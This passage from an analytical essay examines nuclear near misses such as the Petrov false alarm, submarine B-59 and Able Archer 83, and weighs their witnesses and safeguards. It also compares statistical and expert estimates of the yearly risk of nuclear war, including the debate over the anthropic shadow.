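Both lists are probably incomplete. Lewis and colleagues warn that the known cases may be only a small part of the total, and that the United States and Britain look worse than other countries partly because they release more information. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports finding almost no documents on Soviet accidents, but he is fairly confident that memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories have revealed the most serious ones.

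### A grading procedure

Instead of asking whether an incident was "close", we can grade it with four questions.

1. Who are the witnesses, when did they first speak, and could they have known what they report?
2. How many further steps stood between the incident and the use of a nuclear weapon?
3. Could a single cause have defeated several of those steps at once?
4. What have newly opened archives added to the story, or taken away from it?

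A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the second question matters. Shortly after midnight, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the usual telling, he prevented a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues add that Soviet leaders would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

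Podvig describes the steps required before a Soviet launch if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. The General Staff's command center would have had to validate the alarm. Its duty officer would then have set up a conference call that almost certainly had to include the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would have sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not an order to launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would have decided whether to fire only after that confirmation.

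The Petrov incident was much further from nuclear war than its reputation suggests. No missiles were coming, so there would have been no explosions to detect, and the mistake would probably not have led to a launch even if Petrov had believed the satellites. There was some risk because the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, but Podvig explains that this would have been an extremely risky choice and that Soviet planners had not built their strategy around it. Petrov's superiors also accepted his judgment at once.

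Counting the checks between a false alarm and a launch is not enough to judge how close an incident came if those checks can fail together. Suppose there are three checks, and each fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail in one incident out of a thousand. Now suppose that in 5% of incidents everyone already believes that war has begun, and each check then fails 80% of the time. If failures are rare enough in the other incidents that each check still fails one time in ten overall, all three fail together in about 2.6% of incidents, which is 26 times as often as when the checks are independent.

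Two American false alarms show how an independent check works. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the missile warning system and looked like a Soviet attack. Radars unconnected to the exercise showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected them. The cause was a faulty computer chip that could not affect the other systems, so they provided an independent check that a second report from the same computer could not have.

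### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba. According to National Security Archive (2022), a collection from the Washington research institute of that name, each carried one nuclear torpedo, while Lewis and colleagues say three. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of the submarines, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. The United States had told the Soviet government about this signal, but the message never reached the submarines' commanders.

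The famous version of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes about four hours of explosions next to the hull. The batteries were almost dead, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to ready it, shouting that the war might already have started and that "we will sink them all". After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and to the political officer, Savitsky calmed down and surfaced.

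Arkhipov gave his account at a Moscow conference in 1997, two years after a newspaper published Orlov's story. He placed the danger later than Orlov had, when B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells past the submarine. Savitsky, the captain, came up and was blinded by the light, and he could not understand what was happening. Within a couple of minutes it became clear that the planes were not shooting at them. Arkhipov said only that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the shells had been aimed at the submarine or around it.

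Arkhipov never mentioned his own role, and used the word "nuclear" only in reference to the newspaper's headline. He was also angry about the article, which he considered part of a plot to defame Soviet naval leaders, so he had a reason to play the incident down. Orlov was on board as a radio specialist, but according to the National Security Archive he did not witness what happened on the conning tower. Savitsky died before he could give a public account.

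The other commanders provide only limited help. The report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, and they tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. Their silence is weak evidence against Orlov's account, because we would expect it whether nothing had happened or a captain had nearly started a nuclear war. In 2012, Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded one of the other submarines, supported part of the story. He said that Savitsky did think the war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. In his account, Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signaling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

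Ketov was not on B-59 and was speaking fifty years later. His version also contradicts Orlov's, in which the submarine was still submerged and Savitsky gave the order to the torpedo officer in person. Unless Savitsky lost his temper twice, at least one account is wrong about how far the order got. American deck logs confirm the practice depth charges and the surfacing on the evening of 27 October, but they can't show what Savitsky said. Two other crew members later supported the claim that he called for the torpedo, though neither was on the tower. Savitsky probably did call for it, but it is uncertain whether anybody began to prepare it.

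A captain may order a torpedo prepared without meaning to fire it. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov had torpedoes readied mainly for show because, according to Lewis and colleagues, he was afraid that the political officer would report him for reluctance.

For B-59 to fire its nuclear torpedo, Savitsky's order had to reach the torpedo officer, the crew had to prepare the weapon, and three senior officers had to agree. According to Lewis and colleagues, the other submarines needed only two officers to agree. These few checks were far from independent, because all three officers were suffering from the same heat and bad air and none had news from Moscow. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov's judgment was a real check mainly because he was still on the tower and could see the signals.

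B-59 may have come within two or three steps of using a nuclear weapon, which is closer than any false alarm on the Chatham House list seems to have come. A general nuclear war was further away, because the torpedo would have had to work and hit its target, and President Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the destruction of American ships.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practiced the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO held the exercise every year, but that autumn was unusually tense. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. According to a popular account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

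The most authoritative support for this account came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. For a secret report completed in February 1990 and released in 2015, the board reexamined American intelligence records and interviewed American and British officials. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger," and that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. The board thought a 1984 American intelligence estimate was too complacent in finding that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, but it also admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

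The board wrote its report before historians had access to Warsaw Pact archives. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, along with interviews with former officials, and finds no sign that leaders feared an attack or considered launching one. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance. They noted that its nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report covers Able Archer in barely more than a page.

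Miles also checked what the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, did. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. Its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters, and the next, on 24 November, was mostly about the economy.

His most damaging finding is that most versions of the war scare go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky recalled a telegram from Moscow, sent on 8 or 9 November, that linked an alert at American bases to preparations for a first strike. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives. His recollections appeared in four books, and later authors cited those books and then one another. For grading, all of this counts as roughly one witness. The British also passed on his warning at the time, which helped shape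 Western beliefs about what the Soviets feared.

Gordievsky linked the scare to Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles replies that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project to build a computer system. Its designers did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made.

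This shows that no computer raised the alarm, but people could still have done so, since they could collect warning signs by hand without a finished computer system. The KGB had sent some of its foreign stations a list of warning signs in February 1983. According to Lewis and colleagues, it also cabled its London station on 5 November, telling it to watch for alerts at military bases.

Other parts of Miles's case are open to dispute. Nate Jones, of the National Security Archive, points out that some Politburo records remain closed, and that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and might have discussed the matter from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits, and that most of the officials Andropov would have summoned denied afterwards that there was a scare. But their denials may partly reflect confusion over names. Marshal Sergei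 Akhromeyev, then a deputy chief of the General Staff, could not remember Able Archer, but he named Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises that included it, as one of the most dangerous.

Miles also stresses the timing, arguing that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, exactly when the exercise turned to nuclear weapons and a frightened government would have been most watchful. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise from 7 November. Lewis and colleagues report that the Soviet air force in Eastern Europe kept its combat flights suspended until 10 November.

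Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, provides evidence for both sides. He reported seeing no sign of preparations for war, which Miles cites as a reason for Soviet calm. In 2015 he said that the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a real strike. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about NATO and the second is about Moscow, but he made the second more than thirty years later, when the war scare was already famous.

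The most important new evidence appeared after Miles's article, in 2021, when the American government released intelligence indicating that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland had ordered his units to make "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". This suggests that parts of the Soviet military went further than a routine show of readiness, though it does not show that anyone in the Kremlin expected an attack. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. We don't know what would have happened if he had advised the opposite, or if an aircraft had crashed or strayed across the border.

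It helps to judge separately whether Soviet leaders nearly ordered a preemptive strike and whether the alerts could have escalated through a mistake lower down. Suppose each claim starts with a 30% chance of being true. If leaders had nearly ordered a strike, the chance that the available Politburo records and memoirs would contain no trace of it might be 10%, against 95% if they had not. Finding no trace then lowers the probability of the first claim to about 4%. But a dangerous moment at an airfield in Poland might easily have left no trace in Moscow. If the chance of finding no trace was 80% in that case, and still 95% otherwise, the probability of the second claim falls only to about 27%.

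Archival evidence has nearly refuted the popular version of Able Archer, in which the Kremlin was close to launching a nuclear attack. The evidence against the second version is much weaker. Most of the remaining records that could help are still secret, and most of the people who could have explained them have died.

### Safeguards or luck

Any near miss can be read as a sign that the safeguards worked, because something stopped the incident, or as a sign that they may have come close to failing, because something had to stop it. Both readings can be true.

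One way to decide between them is to look at how far each incident got before it was stopped. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, then out of 1,000 false alarms the first check stops 900, the second stops 90, the third stops 9, and one gets through. The first two checks should therefore stop 99 alarms for each one that reaches the third. If historians find several incidents that reached the last check and few that stopped at the first, then either the checks were weaker than this or most of the alarms that were stopped early left no record. The second explanation is plausible, because an officer who dismisses a false alarm in thirty seconds is unlikely to write about it in a memoir, and a former Soviet general told researchers that false alarms were frequent.

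Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House authors, has argued elsewhere that most explanations of why nuclear weapons have gone unused leave out luck. Scholars and officials often admit in passing that the world was lucky, but still attribute the outcome to deterrence and good crisis management. For Pelopidas, an escape involves luck if it depended on something outside anybody's control, or on the failure of procedures meant to provide control.

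Some near misses ended safely partly because of one person's judgment or luck. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had an agreed signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack: two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. In November 1962, after his arrest, the calls came. Gervase Cowell, the head of the British intelligence station in Moscow, was supposed to alert London and Washington, but he guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and did nothing. It is hard to credit the warning procedure with this outcome, because the outcome depended on Cowell ignoring it. If Ketov is right, the outcome on B-59 also depended partly on luck, because a man was standing in the way on a staircase.

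Tertrais's emphasis on careful people suggests the reply that armed forces choose and train their officers, and often leave room for judgment on purpose. The rule that several officers had to agree before B-59 fired its torpedo was a safeguard, and Arkhipov may simply have used it as intended. This is a fair point about the rule, but it doesn't explain why Arkhipov was on board, since the brigade's chief of staff could have sailed on one of the other submarines.

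Whether the next person in the same post would probably have done the same thing is a better test than whether someone obeyed the rules. Petrov passes it fairly easily, since his superiors agreed with him immediately and several more steps remained before a launch. It is much harder to be confident that another officer in Arkhipov's place, exhausted and with shells passing overhead, would have done what he did.

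Anyone who argues that the world survived by luck also has to count the bad luck. It was bad luck that the message about the practice depth charges never reached B-59, and that the submarine's radio contact failed on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Counting only the fortunate accidents at the end of each story exaggerates how much good fortune the world has needed. Saying "we were lucky" also leaves out how large the risk was, because people who survive a 5% risk and people who survive a 50% risk can both truthfully say it. Researchers who use near misses to estimate the probability of nuclear war have to put a number on that risk, and the result depends heavily on how they grade a handful of cases.

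### Whether commitment played any part

A nuclear near miss is evidence about the dangers of commitment only if an earlier commitment or standing policy made an error more dangerous. Most near misses are evidence about error alone. A faulty chip, for example, can produce a false alarm in a country that has committed itself to nothing. Writers who warn about binding commitments often cite near misses as if each one supported the warning.

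The table applies this test to the thirteen incidents on the Chatham House list. The last column is a judgment, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several entries.

| Incident | What set it off | Part played by an earlier commitment or standing policy |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, October 1962 | Captain may have mistaken signals for an attack | Large: commanders had advance authority to fire nuclear torpedoes |
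| American spy plane over Siberia, October 1962 | Navigation error | Large: alert rules put nuclear missiles on the fighters sent to escort it |
| British bomber alert, October 1962 | Deliberate precaution | Small: the air commander could raise readiness without asking ministers |
| Penkovsky's signal, November 1962 | Capture of a spy | None apparent |
| Arab–Israeli war, 1973 | A minister's proposal | None apparent |
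| American false alarms, 1979 and 1980 (two incidents) | Exercise data; faulty chip | Depends on how ready the United States was to launch on warning |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Satellite error | Reduced the danger: policy of waiting for explosions |
| Able Archer 83 | Military exercise | Little apparent |
| Soviet coup, 1991 | Plotters took the president's nuclear briefcase | Some: a rule passed authority to two other briefcases, which plotters held |
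| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Advance notice never reached Russian radar crews | Probably reduced the danger, as in 1983 |
| Kargil crisis, 1999 | Pakistani incursion into Indian-held Kashmir | Some: Pakistan made a public nuclear threat |
| India–Pakistan standoff, 2001–2002 | Terrorist attack on India's parliament | Some: a million soldiers stayed mobilized for ten months |

The two clearest cases both happened on 27 October 1962. In one, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him, and the American air command in Alaska sent two fighters to bring him home. Under a standing rule, the higher alert level meant that the American fighters carried nuclear missiles instead of their peacetime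 conventional ones, and a pilot alone in his cockpit was physically able to fire them. The navigation error had nothing to do with commitment, but because of that rule it could have led to a nuclear explosion and not just the loss of an aircraft.

The commitment on B-59 lay in its orders. As Ketov recalled them, commanders were to use their nuclear torpedoes if depth charges broke the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow told them to. Moscow could not reach the submarine by radio to withdraw this authority, so for a few hours the commitment had become lock-in. In Orlov's story, the hull was intact and none of the three conditions had been met. Arkhipov's milder account, which was meant to calm the public, puts B-59 closer to a launch that its orders allowed, because a captain on the surface with shells flying past could well have believed that the second condition had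 been met.

These orders also exposed the Soviet Union to the danger of a commitment without giving it the bargaining power that Schelling saw in binding oneself, because the American crews dropping practice charges apparently did not know that the submarine below them had a nuclear torpedo.

The false alarm of 1983 suggests the opposite. The satellites failed badly, but Soviet planners had earlier considered and rejected relying on launch on warning. They chose instead to ensure that enough missiles would survive an attack, so the leaders could wait. If the planners had chosen to rely on launch on warning, the same error would have been much more dangerous.

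In the 1980s Soviet officials also discussed a system, often called the Dead Hand, that would have launched missiles automatically once it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. They considered notifying the other side whenever they switched it on, to discourage a surprise attack. Such a notice would have made the system the kind of commitment Schelling described. According to Podvig, the idea never had enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated in that mode.

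The best example of two commitments that could collide arose after the last incident in the table. Following the standoff of 2001–2002, India developed plans to respond to an attack by seizing Pakistani territory quickly, before outside powers could intervene. A Pakistani general, Khalid Kidwai, said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if it lost a significant part of its territory, but did not say how much. Pakistan then fielded a short-range nuclear missile. In a future crisis, both governments could follow their plans correctly and end up in a nuclear war. But India may not be firmly bound to its plan. A retired Indian general denied that any such doctrine existed, and an American ambassador doubted that India would ever carry it out.

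## Estimating risk from a record without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a period of 81 years by 2026. If the risk of nuclear use was the same in each of those years, the chance of getting through all of them is the chance of getting through one, raised to the 81st power. At a risk of 1% a year, that is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
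|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The last row gives the 95% upper bound, the yearly risk at which a record without a nuclear war would have had only a 5% chance. The true risk could have been higher, but the chance of such a record would then have been below 5%.

The absence of a nuclear war so far is good evidence against a high annual risk but doesn't show how low the risk is. This record is about eleven times as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 3%, but only 1.08 times as likely at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The difference between those two low figures still matters a great deal because, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, even a chance of one in 1,000 a year adds up over the long term.

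Single best estimates based on the same 81 years can differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on the prior. The uniform prior used earlier for crises gives (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 1.2% a year. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives (0 + 0.5)/(81 + 1), or 0.6%. Someone who began by expecting one nuclear war in 1,000 years might use (wars + 1)/(years + 1,000), which gives 0.09%.

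The count also leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note that one nuclear war in the 72 years that nuclear weapons had then existed suggests a rate of 1 in 72 per year. They reject this estimate, partly because only one country had the bomb in 1945 and could use it without fear of retaliation.

### What a constant risk hides

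These calculations assume that the risk in 1962 was the same as in any other year. Suppose instead that it was 20% in 1962 and 0.2% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of a record without nuclear use would then be 68%, almost the same as the 70% we would get by spreading the average risk of 0.44% evenly, so we can't tell from the record which assumption is right. But they give very different risks for next year. If the risk is even, it is 0.44% whatever happens, whereas if it is uneven, it is 0.2% in a quiet year and 20% in a year with another missile crisis.

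Most of the eighty-one years without a nuclear war were also years without a serious crisis. If most of the risk comes from crises, it makes more sense to count crises than years. With ten serious crises between nuclear-armed states and no nuclear use, the upper bound on the risk is 26% per crisis.

Some official estimates apply only to particular circumstances. According to Bunn, American agencies thought in 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Russia used no nuclear weapons that year, but this is little evidence against such an estimate unless the counteroffensive did threaten Crimea.

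The risk may also follow a trend. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said in June 2026 that nuclear dangers were rising even though the number of warheads had fallen slightly, to 12,187 (AFP, *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*). He pointed to the breakdown of arms control and competition between the great powers. But a rising risk can still be below the average since 1945, because that average includes the worst years of the Cold War.

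### Adding the near misses

Counting the years without a nuclear war leaves out what historians know about how close the world came to one. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcast host Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses perhaps a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. She then saw that, taken together, these probabilities make the absence of a war very surprising. If ten independent incidents each had a 25% chance of leading to war, the chance that all ten would end safely is only about 6% (0.75¹⁰).

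Galef concluded that her estimates might be wrong, and Ord agreed that such attempts easily go wrong. The arithmetic supports their doubts. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that each of the ten incidents carried a 25% risk or that each carried a 2% risk. If the risk was 2%, all ten would end safely 82% of the time. The safe endings therefore lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 6%.

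Some of the incidents could still have been dangerous. If one of the ten carried a 25% risk and the rest 2%, all ten would end safely 63% of the time. With three at 25% and the rest at 2%, the figure would still be 37%. Survival is strong evidence against a long list of very close calls but hardly any evidence against one or two, and it doesn't show which incidents were the dangerous ones.

### Lundgren's three routes to war

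In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War by considering three ways it could start. In each, a trigger has to occur and then lead to nuclear war. He used the historical record to estimate how often triggers occur, and his own judgment to estimate how often they lead to war. He gave two results, one based on the crises and mishaps that actually took place and one that allows for the number that might have taken place.

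| Route | Trigger | Assumed chance that the trigger leads to nuclear war | Risk from actual events | Risk allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Major military provocation, such as an invasion of Cuba | 50% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| Mishap | Someone mistakes a false alarm or accident for an attack | 10% to 76% | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| Conventional war | War among most of the great powers | 65% | None occurred | 19.2% |
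| All routes | | | 44.3% | 60.9% |

Over the 44 years of the Cold War, the totals correspond to annual risks of 1.3% and 2.1%. At the higher rate, a nuclear war during that period was more likely than not.

For crises, Lundgren started from estimates by two participants in the missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put it at up to 1%, though Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Bundy was looking back 26 years later. Lundgren averaged the two to get 21.3%, then lowered this to 11.5% because neither side took a major military step such as invading Cuba or Berlin. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as a second missile crisis. Because they also passed without such a step, he lowered the figure again, to 7.5% for the missile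 crisis and 7.5% for all the others combined.

For conventional war, he started from a rate of 2.5% a year, based on two general wars between 1855 and 1945, and estimated that nuclear weapons had prevented about 65% of such wars. As he acknowledges, this attributes the long peace between the great powers entirely to nuclear deterrence, though other changes since 1945 may also explain it.

Mishaps contribute the most to Lundgren's risk estimate, and one disputed judgment accounts for more than half of their contribution. He counted a false warning of missile attack as five units of exposure, an ordinary mishap during a crisis as one, and a mishap in calmer times as half. He began by assuming a 10% chance per unit that somebody would mistake a mishap for an attack. After counting one such mistake in 100 units, he lowered this to 1.4%.

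The one mistake is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Petrov reported the alarm as false, but Lundgren classed the incident as a mistake by the Soviet command because Petrov broke procedure and had no hard evidence for his decision. Without that mistake, the chance per unit falls to 0.5%, and the risk from mishaps falls from 34.9% to 14.6%. Lundgren also assumed about a 30% chance of nuclear war if an alarm like Petrov's went uncorrected. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions, which Podvig describes.

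Able Archer 83 has surprisingly little effect on Lundgren's estimate. Lundgren treated it as equivalent to three false warnings of attack, with a 76% chance that a mistake would have led to war. But dropping it from the model lowers the risk from mishaps only to 33.2%. This reduces the exposure to danger, but it also removes experience of mishaps that nobody mistook for an attack, so the estimated chance of a mistake per unit rises to 1.7%. The archival evidence that undercut the popular story of Able Archer hardly changes Lundgren's result, whereas reclassifying a single alarm more than halves the risk from mishaps.

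Lundgren tested how much his results depended on his assumptions by halving or doubling each of ten inputs. The overall risk was 16.4% with every input at its optimistic value and 94.7% with every input at its pessimistic value. He considers the middle estimate the best available and objects to people choosing whichever end of the range they like. But the historical record can't be used to check his assumed chances of a trigger leading to war, because two of the triggers never occurred and the third occurred at most once.

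Simply counting the years would have produced similar estimates. For 44 years without a nuclear war, the two standard priors give 2.2% and 1.1% a year, close to Lundgren's 2.1% and 1.3%. This may be a coincidence, but the additional detail in his analysis did not move his estimates far from the results of a one-line calculation.

### A model without a result

Baum and colleagues constructed a model of the whole risk and declined to put a number on it. At the top level, they add two products:

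yearly rate of nuclear war = (threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs in an attack × chance that a false belief leads to a strike)

If a serious threat arises once in 20 years and leads to a first strike 5% of the time, it adds 0.25% a year to the risk of nuclear war. If a government falsely believes once in 50 years that it is under nuclear attack, and then launches 10% of the time, that adds another 0.2%, for a total of 0.45% a year. Baum and colleagues divide these two branches into 14 scenarios and list 60 historical incidents that could help to estimate these numbers. They do not give estimates themselves because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war, so any figure would involve a great deal of guesswork.

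The engineer Martin Hellman multiplied four quantities to estimate the risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 leads to a full-scale war between Russia and the United States.

| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could set off such a crisis | 0.06 a year | Three events in about 50 years |
| The event becomes a crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgment |
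| The use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% | Judgment |

The product ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a factor of 25. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, since there could easily have been one or five such events instead of three. The first step would then range from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, and the final range would widen to a factor of about 125. Breaking the risk into steps makes it easier to see where to intervene, but it doesn't make the total more certain when nobody knows the chances of the last steps.

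### What forecasters expect

The alternative is to ask people who have thought about the question. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They also asked 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and a sample of the American public. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public.

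The table compares these answers with earlier forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected, and with one from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project on the first year of that war. The yearly rates for the 2024 survey come from spreading the risk evenly over twenty years.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
| Experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
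| Forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce humanity by a tenth by 2030 | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same event | 0.06% |
| Experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.26% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Same event | 0.05% |
| American public, 2024 | Same event | 0.5% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because a single explosion is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The forecast from 2005 is the highest partly because it covers any nuclear attack anywhere, including one by terrorists. None of the forecasts exceeds the upper bound of 3.6%, so the record since 1945 can't rule any of them out. It provides only weak evidence even for choosing between the superforecasters and the public in 2024. The chance of no such catastrophe in the 81 years since 1945 would be 96% at the superforecasters' rate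 and 65% at the public's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

The estimates behind the medians also vary enormously. Scouras points out that the 79 answers to the 2005 survey ran from 0 to 100%, so most of the experts must have been wrong. Eight forecasters with excellent records agreed no better when, in March 2022, they estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

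The survey by Williams and colleagues also predates the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which Bunn describes as the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. The expert median of about one in 400 a year reasonably summarizes informed opinion in 2024, but it is still opinion, and nobody can check it until 2045.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers argue that a record like this is biased because only survivors can examine it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title term for catastrophes that nobody can find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to look.

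Their simplest example has a catastrophe with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. We can picture 1,000 planets like Earth, with P at 50% and Q at 10%. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and leaves survivors on 50 of them. Together with the 500 planets that escaped, 550 planets now have people who can study the past. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their history. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The general formula for this factor is:

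(1 − P + PQ)/Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody survives such a catastrophe, no historian on any planet will find evidence of one, however common they are.

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Ćirković (2007) gave an earlier version of the example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* and concluded directly that "we tend to underestimate the true catastrophic risk". Baum and colleagues extend the argument to nuclear war and give it as one reason to think that the risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

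### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that any such bias exists. Rose (2024) introduced the paper in an online forum post of the same name, and readers there tested the argument on examples.

In one of these examples, Jack and Jill each watch someone draw balls from a jar and put them back. If a red ball comes up, Jack dies, but Jill is in no danger. Each jar is equally likely to be dangerous, with 20% red balls, or fairly safe, with 2%. Jack and Jill both see ten green balls in a row. A fairly safe jar has an 82% chance of producing ten greens in a row, and a dangerous one has an 11% chance, so Jill can lower her probability that her jar is dangerous from 50% to about 12%.

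Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill, even though he could never have seen a red ball and lived. If 1,000 Jacks have dangerous jars and 1,000 have safe ones, about 107 of the first group and 817 of the second will survive ten draws. Of these 924 survivors, 12% have a dangerous jar. The reader who proposed the game first argued that Jack should discount his evidence because only lucky Jacks get this far, but he changed his mind after simulating the game on a computer.

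The two sides part over whether survival itself counts as evidence. The probability that Jack is alive and has seen only green balls is a product:

(chance that Jack survives) × (chance that a surviving Jack has seen only green)

For Jack, the second factor is 1 for either kind of jar, because if he survived, he can only have seen green balls. Someone who considers only this factor will conclude that Jack learned nothing from them. This is the reasoning behind the shadow argument about a catastrophe that nobody survives. Thomas also counts the first factor, which is much larger for a safe jar. For Jill, the first factor is 1 and the second depends on the jar. The product of the two factors is the same for both players, so they have the same evidence.

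In the example of the planets, 9% is still the correct chance that a survivor's own planet has had a catastrophe, but it is a mistake to treat it as the survivor's best estimate of the risk. Somebody who has never seen rain and therefore puts the chance of rain at zero makes the same kind of mistake, though they were in no danger of dying. Both can avoid it by starting with a reasonable range of risks and adjusting it as years pass without the event.

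Ćirković and colleagues also give a formula for a series of possible disasters, and it supports Thomas. The chance that a disaster occurs and the chance that it is lethal are separate factors in the formula. With their uniform prior, the estimated chance of a disaster is therefore (disasters + 1)/(opportunities + 2), however lethal the disasters are. This gives 1.2% a year for 81 years without a nuclear war, the same as the ordinary calculation.

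Survivors with dangerous jars underestimate their risk. But there are few of them, and just as many Jills with dangerous jars see ten green balls and make the same error. The shadow argument is right that some survivors will be misled, but its conclusion that survivors in general should correct for this is wrong.

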